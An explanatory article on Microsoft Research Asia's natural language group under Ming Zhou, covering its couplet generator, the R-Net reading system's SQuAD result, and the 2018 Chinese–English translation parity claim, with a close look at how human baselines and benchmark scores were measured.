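# Microsoft Research Asia's natural language computing group under Ming Zhou

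## Who were Ming Zhou's group, and what did they work on?

Ming Zhou led the Natural Language Computing group at Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, for about two decades, until the end of 2020. Its field was natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language in tasks such as translation, question answering, conversation and grammar correction. Two results in early 2018 made the group widely known. Its R-Net system scored above the human exact-match figure on a reading test called SQuAD, and a Chinese–English system that it built with other Microsoft teams translated news as well as professional translators did, by Microsoft's measure. Microsoft presented both results that year in a feature on the laboratory's first twenty years.

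### Zhou's career up to Microsoft

Zhou started out in machine translation. He received his doctorate from the Harbin Institute of Technology in 1991, and his thesis project was a Chinese–English translation system called CEMT-I, according to *Ming Zhou*, a career page on the website of Langboat, the company he now runs. The page calls the system China's first in one place and one of the earliest in another; the second claim is safer. CEMT-I ran on rules that Zhou designed by hand. Some rules parsed the Chinese sentence into nested phrases, others rearranged those phrases into an English structure, and a last set produced the English words.

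From 1991 to 1999 Zhou was at Tsinghua University in Beijing, first as a postdoctoral researcher and then as a teacher. From 1993 on, he also led the development of J-Beijing, a Chinese–Japanese translation program, for the Japanese company Kodensha. J-Beijing was also rule-based. Langboat dates the product to 1998 and says it later led the Japanese market.

Zhou joined Microsoft in 1999 and soon took charge of the language group, according to *Zhou Ming, Assistant Director of Microsoft Research Asia NLP Resigns* (2020), a report by the technology news site Synced. China's research community in the field was small. In a 2019 interview, Synced's *Microsoft Research Asia*, Zhou recalled that when the laboratory opened, China had published only one paper at ACL, the field's main conference. By the time of the interview, he was president of the association that runs it. Training people was a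 large part of the group's work in the intervening years, and Langboat counts 500 interns from more than 30 universities.

### Input systems and a chatbot

The group's research went into Microsoft products from the start. Zhou told Synced that its first project was keyboard input for Chinese and Japanese. A user types the sound of a word in Latin letters, and the software has to pick the right character from the many that share that sound. The version the group made for Windows in 2001 used a statistical language model, a set of probabilities that one word will follow another, estimated from a large body of text. It converted the typed sounds into the most probable sequence of characters. The group later made English-learning tools, including the software that became Bing's dictionary.

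The best-known product the group contributed to is probably Xiaoice, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot. Synced credited Zhou's team with creating Xiaoice and its Japanese and American counterparts, Rinna and Tay. Langboat makes the narrower and more believable claim that the group did the research behind the engines that choose a reply. Microsoft had a separate Xiaoice team, and Wei Wu, a member of Zhou's group from 2012 to 2017, lists a post on that team as well. The first engine retrieved a suitable existing reply. The group then added a neural network that composed new replies, and later ran the two together. Langboat credits the retrieval engine with lengthening conversations from 4.3 turns to 21, but doesn't explain how Microsoft measured this.

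### The couplet generator

The couplet generator is smaller than Xiaoice, but its workings are fully public and show how the group thought about language before neural networks.

A Chinese couplet is a pair of matching lines, of the kind that people hang on either side of a door at New Year. As a game, one person sets the first line and another has to answer it. The two lines must have the same number of characters, divided into words in the same way, and each word must face a word of the same type. The meanings should be related without repeating each other. If a character occurs twice in the first line, the answer needs a repetition in the same places. There is a rule for the tone of the last character as well. A classic example runs:

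| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First line | 海 sea | 阔 wide | 凭 allow | 鱼 fish | 跃 jump |
| Second line | 天 sky | 高 high | 任 permit | 鸟 bird | 飞 fly |

Jiang and Zhou (2008), in *Generating Chinese Couplets using a Statistical MT Approach*, treated the second line as a translation of the first. In one respect this is easier than real translation, because no word moves, drops out or gets added. So they took the standard translation machinery of the time and trained it on couplets where it would normally have had bilingual text. Given a first line *F*, the program searches for the second line *S* with the highest total score:

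$$S^* = \arg\max_S \sum_{i=1}^{5} \lambda_i \log h_i(S,F)$$

Each *h* is one measure of quality and each λ is its weight. Four of the five measures score how well the lines match, based on how often a character, or a phrase of up to four characters, appeared opposite another in the training couplets. The fifth is a language model, the same idea as in the input system, and scores how much *S* by itself resembles a line of verse. For training data, Jiang and Zhou collected 670,000 couplets from the web, many from forums where enthusiasts answer each other's lines, and added 300,000 pairs of parallel lines from classical poems.

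Counting alone does not enforce the rules of the game, so filters then remove candidates that break them. For example, if a first line uses 好 ("good") along with its two components, 女 ("daughter") and 子 ("son"), the answer must use another character and its components in the same positions. A final step reorders the remaining candidates, partly by whether characters far apart in the line belong together. "Sky high permit dog bark" scores about as well as "sky high permit bird fly" on the earlier measures, but it ranks lower after this step because barking dogs have little to do with high skies.

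Jiang and Zhou tested the program on 100 first lines that users had typed into their public website. Its top suggestion was acceptable for 21 of them, and at least one of its top ten was acceptable for 73. They admitted that the numbers "seem a little low" but said that people do not do well either when given, say, five minutes per line. A year later, in *Generating Chinese Couplets and Quatrain Using a Statistical Approach*, Zhou, Jiang and He (2009) called the same two numbers "very encouraging". They also extended the method to four-line poems, in which each line after the first is a "translation" of the one before.

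The remark about five minutes matters because both claims of 2018 rest on comparisons of this sort. Jiang and Zhou did have a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or texts on which researchers score and compare systems. Theirs consisted of 451 first lines kept out of the training data, each with about 24 answers by human players. They did not have a human baseline, which is the score that particular people reach under particular conditions. The five minutes were a guess about what such a baseline would look like, and they reported no test of it. Even a real baseline depends heavily on who the people are and how much time and care they take. The same program could score above a tired student with five minutes and below a couplet master with an afternoon.

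### The move to neural networks

The group began experimenting with neural networks for translation after 2012. At first, by Langboat's account, it only added neural scores to statistical systems like the one above. Later it replaced the whole system with a single network trained end to end. Both of the 2018 systems are neural.

The couplet program treats each character as a separate symbol, so its counts for "fish" don't help with "carp". A neural network instead represents each word as a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them little by little over millions of examples to reduce the network's errors. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so what the network learns about one word carries over to similar words.

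A sentence is more than a bag of words, though, and the order has to enter somehow. A recurrent network handles this by processing the words one at a time and updating a running summary, itself a vector:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the summary so far, and *f* is the same learned function at every step. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give different final summaries. In the simplest neural translation systems, one recurrent network, the encoder, compressed the source sentence into its final summary, and a second, the decoder, produced the translation word by word from that vector.

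The trouble is that a single vector has to hold everything, and for a long sentence that is a lot to ask. Attention is the usual remedy. It keeps the vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ from all positions and takes a weighted average of them each time the network needs information:

$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i h_i$$

The weights α are positive and add up to 1. The network recomputes them at each step based on how relevant each position is to that step. When the decoder is about to produce the English word "fish", nearly all the weight might fall on 鱼. Attention can also be used outside translation, for example to connect the words of a question to the relevant words of a passage in a reading system.

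The last idea is the ensemble, in which researchers train several networks that differ in their random starting numbers or their design, then combine their predictions, for example by averaging the probabilities. Each network makes some mistakes that the others don't, so the ensemble usually beats any single member, though it takes several times as much computation. Both of the 2018 results came from ensembles.

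### After 2018

By late 2018 the group's attention was shifting to pre-trained models. In *The Next 10 Years Look Golden for Natural Language Processing Research*, Zhou, Duan and colleagues put these models first among the topics they expected to matter. Researchers first train such a model on a huge amount of ordinary text, without human labels, by having it predict missing words. They then adjust it to a particular task with a much smaller set of labelled examples. Google's BERT, a model of this type, had just taken the lead on SQuAD.

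Zhou wrote that article with Nan Duan, Furu Wei, Shujie Liu and Dongdong Zhang, whose names recur on the group's papers in dblp's *Ming Zhou 0001*, a bibliography of Zhou's publications. Liu and Zhang appear there mainly on translation papers, and Liu also on speech papers. Duan's papers are often about question answering and reasoning, and Wei's about summarisation and pre-trained models. Mu Li also worked on translation. ML Anthology's *Zhou, Ming* lists a 2019 paper he wrote with Liu and Zhou about training a left-to-right and a right-to-left translation model to agree, one of the techniques in the 2018 translation system.

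The group's main response to BERT was UniLM, published in 2019 with Li Dong as first author and Wei and Zhou among the co-authors. BERT computes the vector for each word from the words on both sides of it. That suits tasks such as finding an answer in a passage, but it is awkward for writing text, where the words to the right do not exist yet. UniLM handles both cases with a single network of attention layers and one set of weights. During pre-training, a mask sets certain attention weights to zero, which controls which words each position can draw on. Under one mask, a position can draw only on the words to its left. Under another, it can draw on the whole text. A third mask splits the text in two. Every position can draw on the first part, and positions in the second part can also draw on the words before them in that part. This suits translation and summarisation, where the whole source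 is available before writing begins. Langboat reports that UniLM compared favourably with BERT on several tests of understanding, including SQuAD 2.0, and set new records on five datasets for text generation.

Other pre-trained models followed in 2020. Duan co-wrote the paper on CodeBERT, which covered programming languages as well as human ones, and Wei co-wrote the paper on LayoutLM, which used the position of text on a page as well as the words.

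Zhou announced his departure on 17 December 2020. He wrote, as quoted by Synced, that he had come to Microsoft to build a first-rate language group and to help bring research in China and Asia up to world level, and that "it seems that these two goals have been achieved". He went to Sinovation Ventures, the investment firm of Kai-Fu Lee, who had been the first head of the Beijing laboratory. Sinovation Ventures' *Chief Scientist* lists him as chief scientist of its AI institute. In June 2021 he founded Langboat with the firm's backing. The company makes a series of language models called Mengzi and sells mostly to businesses, with finance as its main market. Wu had left Microsoft by then or soon after, and later led language research at the delivery company Meituan before joining Ant Group.

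The group still exists as the General Artificial Intelligence Group, according to Microsoft Research Asia's *General Artificial Intelligence*, and its topics now include speech, images and AI agents as well as text. As of 2026, Furu Wei leads it and is also chief scientist of the whole laboratory, according to Microsoft Research's *Furu Wei*. Nan Yang, who co-wrote UniLM with Wei, is still there as a principal researcher.

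## How did R-Net work, and did it read better than people?

Yang was also one of the main developers of R-Net, with Wenhui Wang, an intern from Peking University. The program takes a passage and a question, and marks the words in the passage that answer the question. In January 2018 its answers matched the expected wording slightly more often than those of the crowdworkers who served as the human baseline, though the crowdworkers were still ahead on the test's other official score. This was a real achievement, but a much narrower one than reading better than people.

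### The test

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) from 536 articles, drawn at random from the 10,000 most prominent on English Wikipedia. They hired crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, to write up to five questions about each paragraph. The web form blocked copying and pasting to push the workers to use their own words. The dataset has 107,785 questions, and the answer to each is an unbroken stretch of the paragraph. About a tenth of the articles went into a test set that Stanford keeps secret, so a team that wants a score has to send Stanford its program.

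The group's technical report, *R-NET* (2017), gives a typical example, a passage in which the inventor Nikola Tesla asks the financier J. P. Morgan for more money. Morgan wants to know what happened to the money he already gave, and Tesla replies that he "was affected by the Panic of 1901". The question, in the crowdworker's wording, is "On what did Tesla blame for the loss of the initial money?", and the expected answer is "Panic of 1901".

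SQuAD has two scores. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to one of the accepted answers, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision *P* is the share of words in the given answer that also occur in the accepted one, recall *R* is the share of words in the accepted answer that occur in the given one, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

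If there are several accepted answers, the best match counts. The final score is the average over all questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. Three possible answers to the Tesla question would score as follows:

| Answer | EM | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Panic of 1901 | 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1 |
| affected by the Panic of 1901 | 0 | 3/5 | 3/3 | 0.75 |
| breach of contract | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |

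A teacher would accept the second answer and reject the third, but both score zero on EM. Their F1 scores differ, though the third answer still gets some credit for containing the word "of".

### From question to answer in four steps

R-Net first turns each word of the question and the passage into a vector. One part of the vector comes from a ready-made list, and a small recurrent network computes the other part from the word's spelling. The spelling helps with rare names, which are missing from the list and would otherwise all get the same vector. Larger recurrent networks then run over the question and the passage in both directions, so that each word's vector also reflects its neighbours. The resulting vectors are $u^Q_j$ for the question words and $u^P_t$ for the passage words.

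**Matching the passage to the question.** So far the passage vectors are the same whatever the question is. For each passage word, R-Net therefore uses attention to compute a weighted average $c_t$ of the question vectors. At "affected", for example, a lot of the weight might fall on "blame". But most of a passage has nothing to do with any given question. The Tesla passage goes on to a foreclosure, which is no help here. So Wang and Yang added a gate:

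$$g_t = \text{sigmoid}(W_g[u^P_t, c_t])$$

The square brackets join the two vectors end to end, $W_g$ is a table of learned weights, and the sigmoid function squeezes every number into the range between 0 and 1. R-Net multiplies the joined vector by the gate, number by number, before feeding it to the next recurrent network:

$$v_t = \text{RNN}(v_{t-1},\; g_t \odot [u^P_t, c_t])$$

Where the gate is close to 0, almost nothing of that word gets through.

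**Matching the passage to itself.** A recurrent network's running summary can hold only so much, and the clue that settles a question may be several sentences away from the answer. R-Net deals with this by applying attention a second time, now from each passage word to all the words of the passage:

$$\tilde{c}_t = \sum_i b_{ti} v_i, \qquad h_t = \text{BiRNN}(h_{t-1}, [v_t, \tilde{c}_t])$$

Here $b_{ti}$ are the attention weights, and BiRNN is a recurrent network that runs in both directions, with another gate filtering its input. In the conference paper on R-Net, *Gated Self-Matching Networks for Reading Comprehension and Question Answering*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2017) plotted these weights for a passage in which the answer was "Egg of Columbus". From the answer's position, the heaviest weights fell on "Tesla", "device" and "known", the words that tie it to the question.

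R-Net's last step, a pointer network, computes attention weights over the passage and uses them as probabilities, first that the answer starts at each word, then that it ends there. The most probable start and end mark the answer. This avoids scoring every unbroken stretch of words one by one; a 100-word passage contains 5,050 of them. Training adjusts all four steps together to raise the probabilities of the correct start and end.

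To find out how much each part contributed, Wang and colleagues removed parts and retrained the network. These are the scores on SQuAD's development set, the public tenth of the data that researchers use for checking their work:

| Version | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 71.1 | 79.5 |
| Without spelling vectors | 69.6 | 78.6 |
| Without the gate | 67.9 | 77.1 |
| Without self-matching | 67.6 | 76.7 |
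| Without the gate or self-matching | 65.4 | 74.7 |

The two new ideas together added 5.7 points of EM, a large gain when competing teams were often less than a point apart. The network did best on "when" and "who" questions and poorly on "why" questions, whose answers can take almost any form. Its scores also fell as the expected answers got longer.

### What helped and what didn't

By May 2017 the group had added another recurrent layer after the self-matching step. A single network now scored 72.3 EM on the secret test. An ensemble of 18 networks, which differed only in their training runs, scored 76.9 and held first place. For each question, the ensemble gave the answer with the highest total confidence across all 18 networks.

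Unusually, *R-NET* also has a section on ideas that failed. The group tried three ways of adding grammatical information, and none helped. Extra steps for chaining several facts together ("multi-hop inference") didn't help either, possibly because such questions were too complex to learn from the available data. The group also trained a program to write new questions about Wikipedia, but the questions weren't good enough to be useful as training data.

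The most revealing failure was sentence ranking, which meant finding the right sentence first and then looking for the answer inside it. The best ranking model picked the right sentence only 86% of the time, while R-Net, without being trained to pick sentences, chose an answer in the right one over 92% of the time. R-Net's EM was about 72, so on roughly a fifth of the questions it found the right sentence but marked different words from the accepted answer. Some of those answers were wrong, and others were presumably of the "affected by the Panic of 1901" kind. Much of the remaining competition on SQuAD was therefore about exactly where an answer should begin and end.

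### January 2018

On 3 January 2018 the group submitted a version of R-Net that scored 82.650 EM, compared with the human figure of 82.304. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, scored 82.440 with its own system at about the same time.

Who was first depends on the date one uses, since Microsoft most likely submitted first but Alibaba got its result first. Citing the leaderboard, Microsoft dated its own submission to 3 January and Alibaba's to 5 January. *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, on Alibaba's news site Alizila, dates Alibaba's score to 11 January. The press credited Alibaba because Microsoft's score became final a day after Alibaba's, as Lee (2018) explained in *Microsoft, Alibaba AI programs beat humans in a Stanford reading test*. This would also explain why Wang, Yan and Wu (2018), in their paper on Alibaba's system, *Multi-Granularity Hierarchical Attention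 Fusion Networks for Reading Comprehension and Question Answering*, claimed first place as of 12 January, which would be odd if Microsoft's higher score was already up.

It is less clear how R-Net gained almost six points in eight months. The group promised to update its technical report whenever there were significant improvements, but the report describes the system of May 2017, and Microsoft's web page for *R-NET* still labels it a work in progress. Slides from a 2018 talk on Microsoft's systems, on the International Association for Pattern Recognition's website (IAPR 2018), list the gate and self-matching as the key ideas, but the 2017 system already had both.

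One plausible guess is that R-Net's gain came from better word vectors. Alibaba's system used ELMo, a pre-trained language model that computes a word's vector from the sentence around it. ELMo raised the score of another reading system, DocQA, from 72.1 to 78.6 EM, about as much as R-Net gained.

The slides also show that progress was gradual. The last records before a system beat the human score were 81.003, 81.685 and 82.136, and 82.304 stood out only because it was the human score.

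R-Net's lead of 0.346 points on exact match (EM) comes to 33 of the test's 9,533 questions. R-Net and the crowdworkers each missed the exact wording on roughly 1,650 to 1,700 questions. The lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if there were no more than about 280 questions that one side got and the other missed. The two would then have had to share over 90% of their misses, which is hard to believe of a neural network and a crowd of people. It is therefore fair to say that R-Net did about as well as the crowdworkers on EM, but not that it did better.

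People did clearly better on F1, scoring 91.2 to 88.6 for Alibaba's system. No system reached the human score until September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), so R-Net was below it too. When an answer was not an exact match, the crowdworkers still averaged an F1 of about 50 and Alibaba's system about 35, as can be calculated from the exact-match and F1 scores. People's inexact answers were usually close to the accepted wording, while the program more often gave a different answer altogether.

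### Who were the humans?

Stanford's "human performance" score came from comparing workers' answers with one another, not from a formal test of human readers. For each question in the development and test sets, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two answers in addition to the question writer's own. They treated the second answer to each question as the human prediction and marked it against the others. The workers who gave the extra answers earned $9 an hour and were advised to answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds per question.

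This method puts people at a disadvantage. A program gets credit for matching any of the three or more accepted answers, but the human answer is itself one of those, so it has one fewer to match. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most mismatches between people came from inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", rather than from mistakes. Workers were told only to pick the shortest stretch of text that answered the question. R-Net could learn from over 87,000 training examples where crowdworkers tend to start and stop, a skill that is hardly what most people mean by reading.

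The human baseline has also changed for reasons unrelated to reading. It was 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 in the 2016 paper, which used version 1.0 of the dataset, and rose to 82.3 and 91.2 for version 1.1. Machines scored about the same on both versions, and the 2018 paper on the next version of SQuAD lists the higher human figures without explaining the increase. If the old figure had stood, the headlines would have come some time in 2017, when the next record after R-Net's 76.9 reached 77.688. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a competing dataset, reports a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD, measured with a different method. Human F1 scores on SQuAD thus varied by more than ten points depending on the method and version, while Microsoft's lead on EM was a third of a point.

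Most of these problems made the human score too low. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, said themselves that the version 1.1 figure probably underestimates people, since it rests on a single answer per question. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, agreed and added that low pay may have made the workers less careful. Microsoft did not cause these problems. Stanford set and published the human score that R-Net beat, and it ran the programs on questions that the group had never seen.

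### Headlines and objections

The press went further. Bloomberg's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) was about Alibaba, and according to the headline on Lee's story, both companies' programs beat humans. Microsoft announced an AI that could answer questions about a document "as well as a person" and called this a "human parity milestone". The parity claim holds for EM but not for F1, which the announcement left out. But in the same announcement, Zhou said that people were still much better than machines at grasping the complexity and nuance of language.

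Specialists objected within days. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote, in a post that The Next Web reproduced, that the test shows machines can highlight relevant passages, "not that they understand those passages". Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, told the fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2018) that SQuAD was a benchmark for machine learning methods and not a realistic test of reading comprehension in the everyday sense. Full Fact overstated the criticism when it wrote that the human score was only there to reveal badly worded questions, because Rajpurkar and colleagues had collected the extra answers partly "to get an indication of human performance".

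Marcus's distinction is good, but it needs testing. If a program only highlights words that look relevant, words that look relevant but aren't should be able to fool it.

### Harder questions

Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford had already tried this in 2017. They added a distracting sentence to each passage, one that resembled the question but didn't change the correct answer. For the Tesla passage, the sentence might be "Edison blamed the loss of his savings on the Panic of 1893". A person who reads the question properly will ignore it.

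Many programs scored much lower on this test. Wizwand's *Machine Reading Comprehension on SQuAD AddOneSent*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores for one version of it. An ensemble of BiDAF, a well-known attention-based system, scored 81.5 F1 on the ordinary SQuAD test but 46.9 with the added sentence. ReasoNet, another ensemble, fell from 82.6 to 49.8. R-Net isn't on the list, so its drop is unknown. It may have been smaller, since the best system listed, a single network called R.M-Reader, scored 67. Rajpurkar and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a program trained on similar distractors is no longer easy to fool with them.

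A deeper problem was that every SQuAD question had an answer in the passage, so a program only had to find the part that fitted best, without checking whether it answered the question. R-Net could not decline to answer, because its pointer network always outputs a start and an end. In SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues added 53,775 questions whose passages contain a tempting wrong answer but no right one. For example, one question asks "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" Its passage, on conservation law, mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is the tempting wrong answer.

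The best system tested was DocQA with ELMo, given a "no answer" option and retrained on the new questions. People now had about a minute per question, and the human answer was the majority vote among an average of 4.8 answers.

| | Best system, F1 | People, F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 85.8 | 91.2 | 5.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.3 | 89.5 | 23.2 |

Even 66.3 overstates how well the system read, since a program that answered none of the questions would have scored 48.9. Some of the wider gap may come from the fairer treatment of the humans, but the system's score fell by almost 20 points while the human score hardly changed. This is the best evidence that a system could score close to humans on SQuAD 1.1 without reading nearly as well as they do.

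By the AI Index's count, machines passed the human F1 score on SQuAD 2.0 in March 2019, ten months after the first results, even though that version included unanswerable questions. Pre-trained models such as BERT were soon well above both human baselines, and by 2020 the best F1 scores were 95.4 on version 1.1 and 93.0 on version 2.0.

Researchers mostly did the latter. The top entry on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard dates from June 2021. By 2023 Declerck and colleagues counted SQuAD among the saturated benchmarks, on which scores are too high to distinguish good systems from one another. They also noted that ChatGPT, without special training for the task, did about 20% worse on SQuAD 2.0 than the best specialised systems, though few people would have called those systems the better readers.

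## How did Microsoft conclude that its translations matched human ones?

A computer can mark SQuAD answers against a few accepted wordings, but it can't mark translations this way because two good translators will rarely write the same sentence. So to support its March 2018 claim, Microsoft paid bilingual people to score translations of Chinese news without telling them which were human. Its best system averaged 69.0 out of 100, and a human translation it had commissioned averaged 68.5. The difference was not statistically significant, and Microsoft called this human parity.

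### Who built the system, and what they meant by parity

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) describes the system and its evaluation. The paper has 24 authors from three teams, with Zhou listed last. In a Microsoft Research podcast (2018), Arul Menezes, who led the machine translation team at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, said that the Beijing laboratory's machine learning team contributed dual learning and deliberation networks, while Zhou's group worked on making left-to-right and right-to-left translation agree. The project took less than a year. Menezes had expected it to take a couple of years, and Xuedong Huang, who ran Microsoft's speech and language work, recalled a five-year target in a later Microsoft Research podcast (2019).

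Hassan and colleagues defined human parity in two ways. Under the intuitive definition, a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be as good as a human's. Because that is one person's opinion of one translation, and the same person might well prefer the human translation of the next sentence, they tested a statistical definition instead. Raters score machine and human translations of a whole test set, and the machine reaches parity if the two sets of scores show no statistically significant difference.

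This can at least be tested, but failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. With only ten ratings, almost any two translators would tie. How convincing a tie is depends on the number and quality of the ratings.

The test set came from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where teams compete to translate the same unseen news text. According to WMT's *Shared Task* (2017), the organisers planned to sample online newspapers from August 2016, with equal amounts of Chinese and English, and have professionals translate each half into the other language. Half of the "Chinese" sentences were therefore translations from English, which critics later emphasised. Menezes said his team wanted a public test set that other researchers had worked on, and WMT had just added Chinese. The language pair also has plenty of training data. Menezes called it a "best-case situation"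 in Microsoft's announcement.

### How the system worked

During development the teams tracked progress with BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 that compares a translation with a reference, usually a human translation of the same text. BLEU counts how many of the translation's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of translations that are too short.

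Microsoft started with a Transformer, a type of network that relies on attention instead of recurrence. After training on 18 million pairs of Chinese and English sentences, it scored 24.2.

The teams used back-translation because text in one language is much easier to find than translated text. They had an English–Chinese model translate English sentences into Chinese, then added the resulting pairs to the training data for the Chinese–English model. That model still learns to produce real English, even though the Chinese in these pairs may be clumsy. The score rose to 25.57.

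**Dual learning.** In Microsoft's *Neural Machine Translation Enabling Human Parity Innovations In the Cloud* (2019), the translation team compared this method to something people do with online translators. Before sending an email in a language they can't read, they translate it back to see whether it has strayed from the original. Dual learning turns that check into a training signal:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x;\, \theta_{x\to y})\, \log p(x \mid y;\, \theta_{y\to x})$$

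Here *x* is a Chinese sentence, *y* is a possible English translation, and each θ stands for the weights of one of the two models. The first factor is the probability that the Chinese–English model produces *y*. The logarithm is the reward, which rises with the probability that the English–Chinese model recovers *x* from *y*. There are too many possible English sentences to sum over, so the program draws a translation from the Chinese–English model and uses its reward as an estimate.

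If the Chinese sentence is about a meeting on Tuesday and the English translation leaves out the day, the English–Chinese model is unlikely to restore it, so the reward is low and training makes that translation less likely. This works on Chinese text that has no human translation. The reward alone would also favour stilted word-for-word English, which is easy to translate back, but the models also kept learning from real sentence pairs. On those pairs, training penalised the two models when their probabilities were inconsistent with each other.

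Dual learning brought the score of Microsoft's single system to 26.51. That was already above the 26.40 scored by the best system in the 2017 competition, an ensemble by the Chinese search company Sogou.

**Deliberation networks.** A decoder that writes from left to right can't revise earlier words, so a poor early choice affects everything after it. A deliberation network has two decoders. The first writes a complete draft, and the second writes the final version with attention over both the Chinese sentence and the draft. While choosing the third word, the second decoder can use the draft's version of the tenth. This raised the score to 27.40.

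Zhou's group also approached the problem by training one model to write English from left to right and another to write it from right to left. A left-to-right model, for example, has to choose between "there was" and "there were" before it has written the noun that determines the verb, while a right-to-left model has already written the noun. During training, a penalty for differences between the two models' probabilities pushes both towards translations to which both assign a high probability.

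The group combined this with joint training, which extends back-translation to both languages. The Chinese–English and English–Chinese models make training data for each other, and the improved models then translate the text again. This repeats until scores on a separate development set stop rising. Starting from back-translation, agreement and joint training together reached 27.38, almost the same as dual learning with deliberation.

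At first, the systems used only WMT's own training data. Hassan and colleagues then tried adding 100 million sentence pairs from United Nations documents, subtitles and the web. Many such pairs are bad because the sentences don't match or one of them is machine output. To filter these out, they trained a network to translate in both directions without any language labels, so that a Chinese sentence and its English translation ended up with similar vectors. They rejected pairs whose vectors were not similar enough.

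A larger network scored 27.60 when trained with an additional 35 million pairs chosen this way, against 26.68 with the same number chosen by a standard method. Adding 50 million pairs gave a slightly lower score, 27.45.

Combo-6, the system that raters scored highest, is an ensemble of nine networks, three each from the deliberation, agreement and filtered-data work. Each network proposes eight translations of a sentence, and a re-ranking program picks one. The program does not splice pieces of different translations together, which Menezes said can destroy a sentence's fluency. The ranking takes into account each network's own score, the probability of the English under a language model trained on news, and how well the right-to-left model rates the candidate. A model also translates each candidate back into Chinese so that the program can compare the result with the original.

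| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Transformer base | 24.2 |
| + back-translation | 25.57 |
| + dual learning | 26.51 |
| + deliberation network | 27.40 |
| Back-translation + agreement + joint training | 27.38 |
| Back-translation + larger network + 35 million filtered pairs | 27.60 |
| Combo-6 | 28.42 |

### Why BLEU could not settle the matter

A gain of four BLEU points over a strong baseline is large, but it doesn't show how close a system is to a human translator. BLEU scores didn't even rank the systems correctly. Hassan and colleagues scored the systems against three references: WMT's original, a new human translation called Reference-HT, and Reference-PE, which people made by correcting Google Translate's output.

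| System | BLEU, WMT reference | BLEU, Reference-HT | BLEU, Reference-PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 33.56 | 17.70 | 46.97 |
| Combo-6 | 28.07 | 20.70 | 29.90 |
| Sogou | 26.37 | 19.71 | 30.69 |

(Combo-6 has 28.07 here because the earlier 28.42 used an improved version of the WMT reference.)

Google leads by more than five points on the WMT reference but trails by three on Reference-HT, and human raters ranked it last. Its very high score on Reference-PE is expected, since that text began as Google's own output. Hassan and colleagues had observed that crowd workers hired to write references often start from online machine translation, and Google's lead on the WMT reference suggests that some of them did so here.

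Even with a sound reference translation, scores based on matching its wording can penalize correct translations. If the reference has "the talks broke down" and a system produces "negotiations collapsed", the system gets no credit. As translations improve, more of the remaining differences are harmless ones like this. Hassan and colleagues called such scores "nearly useless" for judging translations of about human quality.

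### How people scored the translations

Microsoft instead used direct assessment, in which a rater sees one translation at a time and scores it on a slider from 0 to 100. WMT used the same method in 2017 but had raters compare each translation with the reference, so they only needed to know English. Since a bad reference would distort those ratings too, Microsoft showed its raters the Chinese sentence, which required bilingual crowd workers. They rated how accurately the English conveyed the meaning of the Chinese, not how well it read, and they saw each sentence without the surrounding article.

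The raters scored nine sets of translations. Three were reference translations, three came from versions of Microsoft's combined system, and the others came from Sogou and the public Google and Microsoft translators as they stood in October 2017. For Reference-HT, the human benchmark, Microsoft hired a translation vendor and told the translators to work from scratch, without online tools.

Microsoft ran six rating campaigns, each with 15 raters who worked for about two hours. Three raters scored each translation. Three campaigns covered the same random sample of the test set, with nearly the same raters each time, and the other three covered new samples.

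Some people rate generously and others harshly, so Hassan and colleagues converted each rating to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that rater's own average. An 80 becomes +1 if the rater averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20, but −0.5 if the rater averages 85 with a standard deviation of 10.

They then sorted the translations into clusters with a rank-sum test, which checks whether one set of scores tends to be higher than another. Everything in a higher cluster beats everything in a lower one at the 5% level, while translations within a cluster count as tied. These are the main results, from the three campaigns on the same sample:

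| Cluster | Translation | Average score | Average z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combo-6 | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| 1 | Reference-HT (human) | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| 1 | Combo-5 | 68.9 | 0.216 |
| 1 | Combo-4 | 68.6 | 0.211 |
| 2 | Reference-PE (human corrections of Google) | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| 3 | Sogou | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| 3 | Original WMT reference (human) | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| 4 | Microsoft Translator, October 2017 | 56.0 | −0.398 |
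| 4 | Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 | −0.468 |

The scores of Combo-6 and Reference-HT differ by less than a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which is parity by the paper's definition. Combo-6's large lead over the public translators of five months earlier shows how much the new methods had achieved.

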